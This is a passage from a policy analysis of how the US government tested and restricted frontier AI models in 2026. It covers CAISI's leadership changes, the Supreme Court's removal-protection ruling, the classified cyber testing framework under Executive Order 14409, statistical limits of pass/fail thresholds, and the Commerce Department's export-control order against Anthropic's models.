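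The concern about Burns's ties to Anthropic was reasonable up to a point, since a director could favour his old colleagues over their rivals without meaning to. But whoever chose Burns must have known where he had worked. He had given up his Anthropic shares, and he could have stayed out of decisions about the company. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and there is no report that the White House objected to him. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano left OpenAI years ago and does not run the institute. Still, Burns had to leave about two months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, so the feud plausibly contributed.

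His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). While he was director, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials about Mythos, but others decided what happened to it. No report connects either experience with his resignation, though either could have frustrated him.

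Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs NIST, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November. An acting director is in a weak position to resist pressure, since the administration can replace him at any time by naming a permanent director.

### The contest over who tests

The Next Web reported that three groups in the administration were competing to control testing while CAISI was changing directors, and that people involved called it a "knife fight". The Commerce Department had the agreements with developers. Security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. A third group, aides sympathetic to industry, argued that any regulation could cause the United States to lose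 its lead.

Commerce seemed to be ahead on 5 May, when NIST announced CAISI's new testing agreements. NIST took the announcement down within days. Its staff did not learn why, but the Journal's sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on testing.

Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The order he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Semafor quoted Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory". The Journal's sources saw the order as a win for the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury Secretary,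 Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more.

Companies seem to have gotten a shorter review, and security officials more control over it. The order left CAISI worse off, and some officials complained that it told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

The White House also published a national security memorandum on AI that week. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, Hindustan Times reported. The security work due by October included a partnership in which developers and security agencies would share intelligence about threats and jointly attack models to find their weaknesses, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That work overlaps heavily with what CAISI does. The omission is notable because CAISI tests for some of the same threats and had recently signed agreements to do so in classified settings.

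The memorandum could also affect individual suppliers. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt models from several companies. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the aim is to reduce reliance on any one vendor. This is a sensible response to the dispute with Anthropic, because a department with several suppliers has less reason to compel one of them. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the department to drop one it dislikes.

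OpenAI also took part in the contest, telling officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, warned that excessive testing could slow the release of models, whichever office was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, so influence was passing to a wider group of officials. The factions also shifted. Transformer reported that Bessent had pushed for more attention to security but later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models.

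The order and the memorandum are public, but most of what is known about the contest comes from reports based on unnamed sources, some of whom presumably wanted their own side to win. These reports contain no claim that a faction sought control of testing to punish Anthropic or help a rival. But if no office clearly has the final say, a company may gain more from friends near the president than from a good test result, and a company without such friends will be at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it.

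### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy but did not give him a testing centre. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can make recommendations, but it has to rely on an agency with legal powers to restrict a model or exclude a supplier. A company that wanted to sue would normally have to challenge that agency's order, even if the task force had recommended it.

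Besides its four leaders, the task force includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services. The members will also consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new ‘Super Intelligence Force’ on AI* (2026).

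Their report is due within 120 days and must cover security, civil liberties and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027, but the White House formally established the task force later and may be counting from that date.

Democrats doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The risk that the task force will be used against particular companies comes more from its membership than from its lack of authority. Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, and the company is suing his department. He should take no part in any recommendation that would affect Anthropic differently from its competitors.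 The same should apply to any outside participant with a financial stake in a developer. No publicly known rule would require either of them to step aside.

The task force may still make oversight more even. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said in October that members were looking for ways to check companies' safety claims independently. He suggested outside auditors whose work the government could verify.

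On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The six companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September on internal controls and outside audits. They agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because all six have the same deadlines, outsiders will be able to see whether the White House criticises one company for a delay it tolerates in another. Comparing the companies' results will be harder, because each company hires its own auditor. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in November what role this arrangement would leave for the government's own testers.

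### An informal line to the White House

By then the testers' place in government had become less clear. Reuters had reported on 12 October that officials from CAISSI would move to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. PBS News and La Nación both ran the AP story, as *AP sources* (2026) and *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, so neither version confirms the other. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, and it is not known whether the arrangement has led officials to alter any finding.

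People who favour closer ties told the Associated Press that these might bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, given how little attention the administration paid to CAISI in June. But Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

An informal reporting line to the White House is worse than a formal one. If the president moved CAISI into the White House by written order, Congress would know whom to question about a suppressed finding. If the staff formally belong to Commerce but take informal instructions from the White House, the Commerce Secretary can deny giving the instructions and the White House can deny running the institute. Testers could still keep the president's advisers informed by sending the same written report to the White House and Commerce at the same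 time, which would also make any later change to the report easier to trace.

### Britain's arrangement and the two budget figures

Britain also placed its institute in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI gets its security expertise by working with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and by recruiting people such as Adam Beaumont, the interim director, who came from GCHQ. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

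These links help explain how the institute has influence without legal powers. Transformer found that the institute's work feeds into British regulation and that it often finds vulnerabilities other government agencies overlook. Finding real faults gives developers a practical reason to cooperate with its testers, and other departments have reason to listen to people they already know.

The British arrangement has some of the same weaknesses as the American one. UK AISI has no statute of its own, so a minister could reorganise it, and Leung's two jobs bring the testers close to the head of government. But her second role is public, unlike the White House office that CAISSI's staff reportedly answer to. British departments must also recruit most civil servants on merit, and those officials normally stay when the government changes. Britain has had no public fight with a developer like the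 Pentagon's with Anthropic, so it is hard to know whether UK AISI would stay neutral in one.

UK AISI also has far more money than its US counterpart. The Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight to one and Transformer at almost six to one, mainly because they give different figures for US funding, $10 million and $15 million respectively. Their ratios imply similar figures for Britain, about $80 million and slightly under $90 million.

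The Transformer and Associated Press ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted $5 million for 2026 from a two-year federal loan in the American budget, and the Associated Press did not. Transformer's ratio is a better guide to what CAISI could spend that year, while the Associated Press's is a better guide to what it can rely on once the loan runs out. A body with so little money of its own is easier to influence, because an official can offer it funds as well as threaten its director.

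### What the Supreme Court left of removal protection

Congress has traditionally protected some officials from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for stated causes. The Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner. The justices reasoned that the agency's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the executive's.

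In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of the three faults for which the law allows removal. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can be responsible for the officials who use it only if he can remove them. He relied on the first Congress's decision in 1789 that the president could dismiss heads of departments, and on a 1926 case in which the justices let President Wilson dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Roberts considered the FTC's work plainly executive because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues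 them. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the idea that Congress may protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". It did not decide whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve or to some specialised courts.

The ruling already affects AI developers through the FTC, because its commissioners now know that the president can dismiss them for opening an investigation he dislikes or refusing to open one he wants. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have another reason to ask how the agency chose its targets, though the ruling does not show that anyone instructed the agency.

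Whether Congress could still shield the head of an AI testing body from dismissal depends on what the body does. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". CAISI has no such mandate, because it tests models only by agreement with their developers. The majority also cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to support the point that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. In that case, the Court allowed a commission partly appointed by Congress to gather information but not to enforce the law.

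A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore qualify for protection. This argument is untested and would be weaker for an institute inside the Commerce Department. Roberts rejected Slaughter's theory partly because it would let Congress take control of whole departments, and Commerce was one of his examples. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) described the space the Court left for independent agencies as "a dark and small room".

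If Congress gave the testing body power to license models or block their release, courts would almost certainly strike down any rule protecting its head from dismissal by the president. American law now seems to allow either a body that can only report on models and whose head has that protection, or a body that can restrict models but whose head the president can dismiss.

Congress has two less obvious options. The first is to limit when the director of CAISSI can be dismissed. The director works under the head of NIST, so a court might treat the director as an inferior officer, a lower-ranking official whom someone other than the president can appoint. Earlier rulings allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of some inferior officers with narrow duties, but The Regulatory Review lists their protection among the matters that *Slaughter* has put in doubt. The second option is to give some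 testing, or a review of the tests, to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. It could not restrict a model either, but it could tell Congress if the published account of a test did not match the data.

A rule that the head can be dismissed only for a stated cause also needs a fair procedure. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. According to Ballotpedia, Roberts wrote that a ruling against her would turn the protection into "little more than at-will employment".

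Such a rule might have helped Burns. The White House would have had to cite a fault such as neglect or malfeasance, and having held a previous job that he had not hidden is hardly either. But officials could still have asked him to resign, and the rule would have protected him only if he was willing to refuse.

### The objection that shielding weakens democratic control

Roberts's argument about accountability applies strongly to AI. Voters can remove a president who lets a dangerous model spread or holds back a useful one without good reason, but not an expert who is protected from dismissal. If that expert exaggerated a risk, the country could lose months of medical or scientific progress, and the president could truthfully say he had no power to intervene. Protection might also simply change whom officials try to please. Roberts warned that agencies outside the president's control often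 become more subservient to Congress, whose members have their own favoured companies and local employers.

Three justices rejected his conclusion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the Constitution's text and history let Congress limit the reasons a president can remove the heads of commissions like the FTC. She wrote that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Congress is elected too, and a president signed the law that protected the commissioners. Voters who want an impartial tester can reasonably ask their representatives to stop later presidents from dismissing one over an unwelcome result.

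The accountability argument is much stronger for the decision to restrict a model than for the test that comes before it. An elected president has a good claim to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, but whether the model can break into a bank's computers is a question of fact. If a tester protected from dismissal reported that it could, the president could still allow its release and defend that choice to voters. A tester who fears dismissal may report what the president wants to hear, and then voters cannot judge the president's decision properly.

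Dismissing officials makes them accountable to the public only if people can find out why they were dismissed. In Burns's case, the public had to rely on competing accounts from unnamed officials. Congress could let the president keep the power to dismiss the head of the testing body but require him to explain his reasons in writing. It already requires him to give Congress written reasons 30 days before dismissing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. Trump ignored this requirement when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

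## Setting the tests, running them and publishing the results

Protecting the head of a testing body from dismissal does little good if other officials can choose a test that one company is bound to fail. Whoever runs a testing programme has to choose which models it covers, set a threshold, get access to the models, run the tests and report the results. An official could favour or harm a company at any of these steps.

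### Who decides what under Executive Order 14409

The American programme rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Section 3 deals only with cyber capabilities. It gave three officials 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, which is a set of secret tests with a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, but did not need their agreement.

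The NSA director makes the final decision, but the order is unclear about what that decision covers. It mentions the threshold and the designation of models in one sentence, and then gives him "such a determination". IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes this to mean that the three departments set the threshold and he decides which models have reached it. On either reading, he has a large say in both decisions, because the NSA also helps write the tests.

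The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as running up to public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait much longer than a month before it can sell the model to everyone.

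The order rules out any reading that would create a licence or permit, and a developer can legally decline to take part. But the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that review windows and partner lists could become something companies feel they have to accept. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company whose review took 60 days could not sue over the 30-day limit.

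### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It showed the framework to a select group of technology companies that month. Smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In early September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. Democrats in Congress were still asking for the framework on 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and no release has been reported since.

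The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the test tasks, they could train their models on them, and the scores would no longer mean much. Some tasks may involve real, unrepaired flaws. If a threshold were published, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would get a rough idea of which attacks the United States thinks it cannot yet withstand.

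On 9 September more than two dozen groups sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, led the effort, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Tim Harper of the CDT told CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) that the public also had a right to know how the government interprets the law here.

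The standards are the hardest part of the groups' request to grant in full, because a complete standard would include the threshold. The rest is easier, since attackers gain nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who signs the decision or how a company can object to it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a division that is roughly right. The government could classify technical detail but would publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's process for deciding.

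The coalition also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would entrench them, as did Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The effect may be fairly small today, because few small developers have a model that could reach a frontier threshold, but it will matter more to those getting close. A company that has read the framework can schedule its release around the review and line up partners, while a newcomer may learn of the procedure a month before its planned launch.

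### Choosing which models to test

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The definition was left to the classified process, which gives officials two ways to treat a company unfairly before any test begins. They can describe the dangerous capability so that it fits one developer's product, or press one developer to submit its model and leave another alone.

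The focus on cyber capabilities already affects companies unevenly. The order is more likely to cover a developer whose models are unusually good at programming than one whose models are unusually good at biology, although Commerce Secretary Lutnick listed biosecurity among CAISI's priorities in 2025. The focus has an innocent explanation, because the government wrote the order soon after Mythos showed what a model could do with software flaws. Still, a programme that covered all the dangers officials say they worry about would be harder to use against one company.

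The best protection against singling out a company is a trigger for oversight that outsiders can apply themselves before anyone has seen a test result. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Computing power is a crude measure of risk, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The European Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, which brings back some discretion. But because the threshold is public, officials have to explain each departure from it, which they would not have to do if it were secret.

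In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If the agency meets that goal, it will have little room to choose among companies. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because neither the government nor the companies have to reveal who took part, as CBS News reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. If officials published a list of the developers they had approached, with dates, outsiders could check whether any had been left out, and the list seems unlikely to reveal any secrets.

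### Fixing the threshold

A threshold that looks objective can still separate two companies by chance. For example, UK AISI reported in May 2026 that a checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
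|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7 |

If a government restricted every model that succeeded in at least half its runs, it would restrict Anthropic's model and leave OpenAI's on sale, and the figures would seem to justify treating them differently.

Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least this large. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20. If the two models were equally capable, each of those ways would be equally likely. The actual result, six successes in Mythos's ten runs and three in GPT-5.5's ten, accounts for 210 × 120 = 25,200 of them, or 15%. Adding every other split that is at least as lopsided, whichever model is ahead, brings the total to 62,120 ways. Dividing that by 167,960 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37.

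If the models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. Ten runs each are too few to tell whether the models are equally capable. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88% for Mythos and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. Both intervals include the 50% threshold, so the data do not show whether either model's true rate is above or below it.

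If two models both succeed 45% of the time, the average of the two results, each has roughly an even chance of reaching five successes in ten runs. A threshold of half would therefore restrict one model and not the other about half the time, even though they have the same success rate.

More runs would help. If the rates had stayed at 60% and 30%, the p-value would have been about 0.11 with 20 runs of each model and about 0.04 with 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, a tester would need roughly 50 runs of each. Showing that a single model's rate is above one half can take even more, about 200 runs for the same chance if its true rate is 60%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, and no number of runs on one simulated network can show how a model would do on a different one.

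Officials should also fix the threshold and the number of runs before they see any results. With six successes for Anthropic and three for the other company, a threshold of four, five or six would restrict only Anthropic. A threshold of three would restrict both companies, and seven would restrict neither. An official who already knew the scores could pick any of these and find a respectable argument for it. An official who can stop testing at any moment can stop when the results favour the company they prefer.

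A security official could fairly object that the government should not have to wait for statistical certainty while a dangerous model goes on sale. Six successful attacks in ten are alarming whatever the p-value, but so are three in ten, especially if an attacker can keep trying. With five independent attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time succeeds at least once in 83% of cases, compared with 99% for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. The government can be justified in acting on weak evidence as a precaution, but it should then apply the same caution to both companies.

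The agencies can fix a threshold in advance even if they keep it secret. They could give the congressional intelligence committees a dated copy before testing begins, together with the planned number of runs, and the committees could later compare it with what the agencies did. Allowing a result between pass and fail would also help. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on the order, proposes that testers report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it or is "undetermined". On ten runs each, both Mythos and GPT-5.5 would be undetermined. The rules would then need to specify what happens after such a result, such as more runs within the same 30 days. Otherwise, officials could use the new category as they liked.

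### Getting access and choosing the trusted partners

The order lets the government have a covered model for "up to 30 days", but it does not define when the period starts. An official who wanted to slow a company down could claim that the files were incomplete or that the testers needed another version. A rival that received its answer in a week would be able to release its model three weeks earlier. The review should start when the developer hands over an agreed list of materials and end automatically after 30 days, unless the agency explains in writing why it needs more time.

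Developers also risk having their secrets exposed. The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that collecting sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers. It also expected companies that take part to face more probing questions about their designs and training data. An official could ask one company for far more than another. A standard list of questions would prevent most of this unequal treatment, and officials could record their reason for any extra request.

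Officials can also influence companies by helping to choose the trusted partners, the businesses that receive a powerful model first. The order lists two purposes, secure innovation and stronger cyber-security for critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing partners. A bank or cyber-security firm that gets the model weeks early can repair its own systems and perhaps sell better products. An official could reward a friendly firm with early access, or hurt a developer by objecting to its most important customers.

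Something similar happened, though with no suggestion of bad faith, when CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 without clear criteria for membership. Its first members were largely big cloud and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. The Federation of American Scientists cites this case in arguing that NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. An applicant would have to show that it has a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. An applicant could not be chosen on the basis of a commercial relationship with the developer. The federation puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year to keep the criteria up to date.

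Two of the proposed criteria need more work. One would require a partner's commercial advantage to match the security benefit it produces for the public, but nobody can measure either very precisely, so officials would again be using their own judgement. The other, a requirement for strong security, could exclude the smaller organisations that the government says it wants to help. Another part of the order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to better tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of them could guard a frontier model well, but they could perhaps use one through a secure service run by someone else, and the criteria ought to allow that.

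### Running the test, and letting someone else repeat it

Two companies' models can take the same test under very different conditions. A model usually does better with more attempts, more computing time and better software tools. It will also look more dangerous without its safeguards. If testers removed the safeguards from only one of the models, the results would not be comparable, though they might appear under the same heading in a table. Scoring can differ as well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even in simple cases such as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

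Giving every developer the same test takes more than giving every model the same questions. The rules should also fix the number of attempts, the computing budget, which safeguards are active and how answers are scored. Models do not all work well with the same tools, so each developer could supply its own tools within the same computing budget. Testers will sometimes have to depart from the rules because a model does something unexpected. They could record the change and, if it affects the result, run the changed test on rival models too.

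The Federation of American Scientists' main objection to the order, set out in a memo, is that the NSA helps to set the standard and then judges whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake, and developers cannot check that the agency treats them consistently. The federation warns that this could lead companies to stay away. It would give the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and AI developers do not pay them. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but would have the centres' written findings to consider. The government already buys cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors examining a product and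 an agency official deciding whether to accept the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. It rejects CAISI partly because CAISI has too little money to finish within 30 days. That argument is slightly odd because the proposed first-year cost is at least three times CAISI's regular budget of $10 million, and the same money could make CAISI much faster. The memo's other, more practical reason is that the order keeps authority with the security agencies, which are unlikely to hand classified work to a civilian institute.

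The proposal deals better with pressure from companies than with pressure from the government. The Pentagon sponsors the centres and pays for their work, and it is also in a legal dispute with Anthropic. A centre that depends on the Pentagon for funding may be reluctant to contradict it about Anthropic. The memo concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". They would still be an improvement, because an official who wanted to change a result would need the help of scientists at another institution, or would have to overrule them in writing. A tester outside the American government would be a stronger check.

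UK AISI is the obvious candidate, but in September 2026 the White House made it harder for the institute to take on that role. According to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The report came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to Kelly when his article appeared.

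The request has a plausible security reason. A model without its safeguards is sensitive, and a government may want to know what it can do before even a close ally receives it. There is also no sign that the request was aimed at one company, since it went to two fierce competitors. But it removes a second opinion when one would be most useful. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the developer then wants to launch, British testers may have no time to find faults that the developer could have fixed. A company that thinks an American result is wrong will also have no independent result to set against it. The American agencies could still test first and let UK AISI begin after a fixed period of, say, ten days.

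### Reporting the result

In June, National Cyber Director Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the new order, according to people familiar with the matter whose account Hindustan Times carried. CAISI kept testing models internally. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman did not explain it. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

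A temporary pause made some sense, because agencies building a classified test would not want a civilian office to publish a similar one. That reason weakened once the framework was finished in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the institute was still not publishing its research. The institute still publishes general guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents, which recommend that developers use independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

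The removal of CAISI's May announcement is harder to explain on security grounds, because the page described the testing agreements in general terms and gave no results. The White House may just have wanted to avoid publicizing arrangements that its order was about to change. The press had already covered the announcement, so removing the page hid little, but the public lost an official record of who had agreed to testing.

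Members of both parties have defended CAISI's published work. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued in a June letter that more of its research would make America's AI industry more competitive. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to provide by 1 September the specific justification for blocking the assessments and removing the documents about the agreements. He was also worried that CAISI no longer published findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The security argument is weakest for these findings, because a report on Chinese propaganda reveals no American company's secrets, and CAISI had already published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

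Stopping all assessments treats American companies alike, but it makes using oversight against one of them easier to hide, because outsiders cannot compare a restricted model with its rivals. Officials can also leak one bad result, and the company will have no published record to put it in context. Under the order, even the developer receives the assessment of its own model only "as appropriate".

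Publishing too much carries risks. A detailed report could show criminals which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system. In 2026, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed years of public reports from its website. An official justified this by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine such reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is serious and also applies to AI tests. Critics were suspicious of the removal because the Pentagon had earlier cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

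The usual compromise is a public report with a classified annex. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked for an answer in that form in August, when they wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. They complained of a "black-box" process and warned that customers who feared sudden restrictions might turn to Chinese models. For a model test, the public part could give the version, the dates, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and the verdict. The annex would hold the tasks, the exact threshold and any unrepaired flaws. The developer should see the report before publication and be able to add a short reply. Officials should report on every model in the same form and on the same schedule, so that they cannot publish one company's failure quickly and delay another's.

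Writing this into law would help but may not be enough. The weapons-testing office was legally required to put its annual reports online, yet it moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. A statute for AI tests should also require the testers to send each report and annex directly to Congress when they send it to the White House. Members of Congress would then know what had been on the public page even if officials took it down.

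## Restricting a model: the June 2026 order on Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market when President Trump's voluntary review programme for frontier models was ten days old and had no tests yet. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The two companies compete for the same customers, so comparing their cases is a fairly good way to check whether officials treat rivals alike.

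### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against certain requests about cyber-security and biology. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to selected organisations.

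At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

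Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

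The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic made several promises to get them lifted. In the letter ending them, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to detect the technique behind the government's complaint. CAISI tested the old and new classifiers and confirmed that the new one blocked the technique, UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reported. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

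### How export controls reached a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

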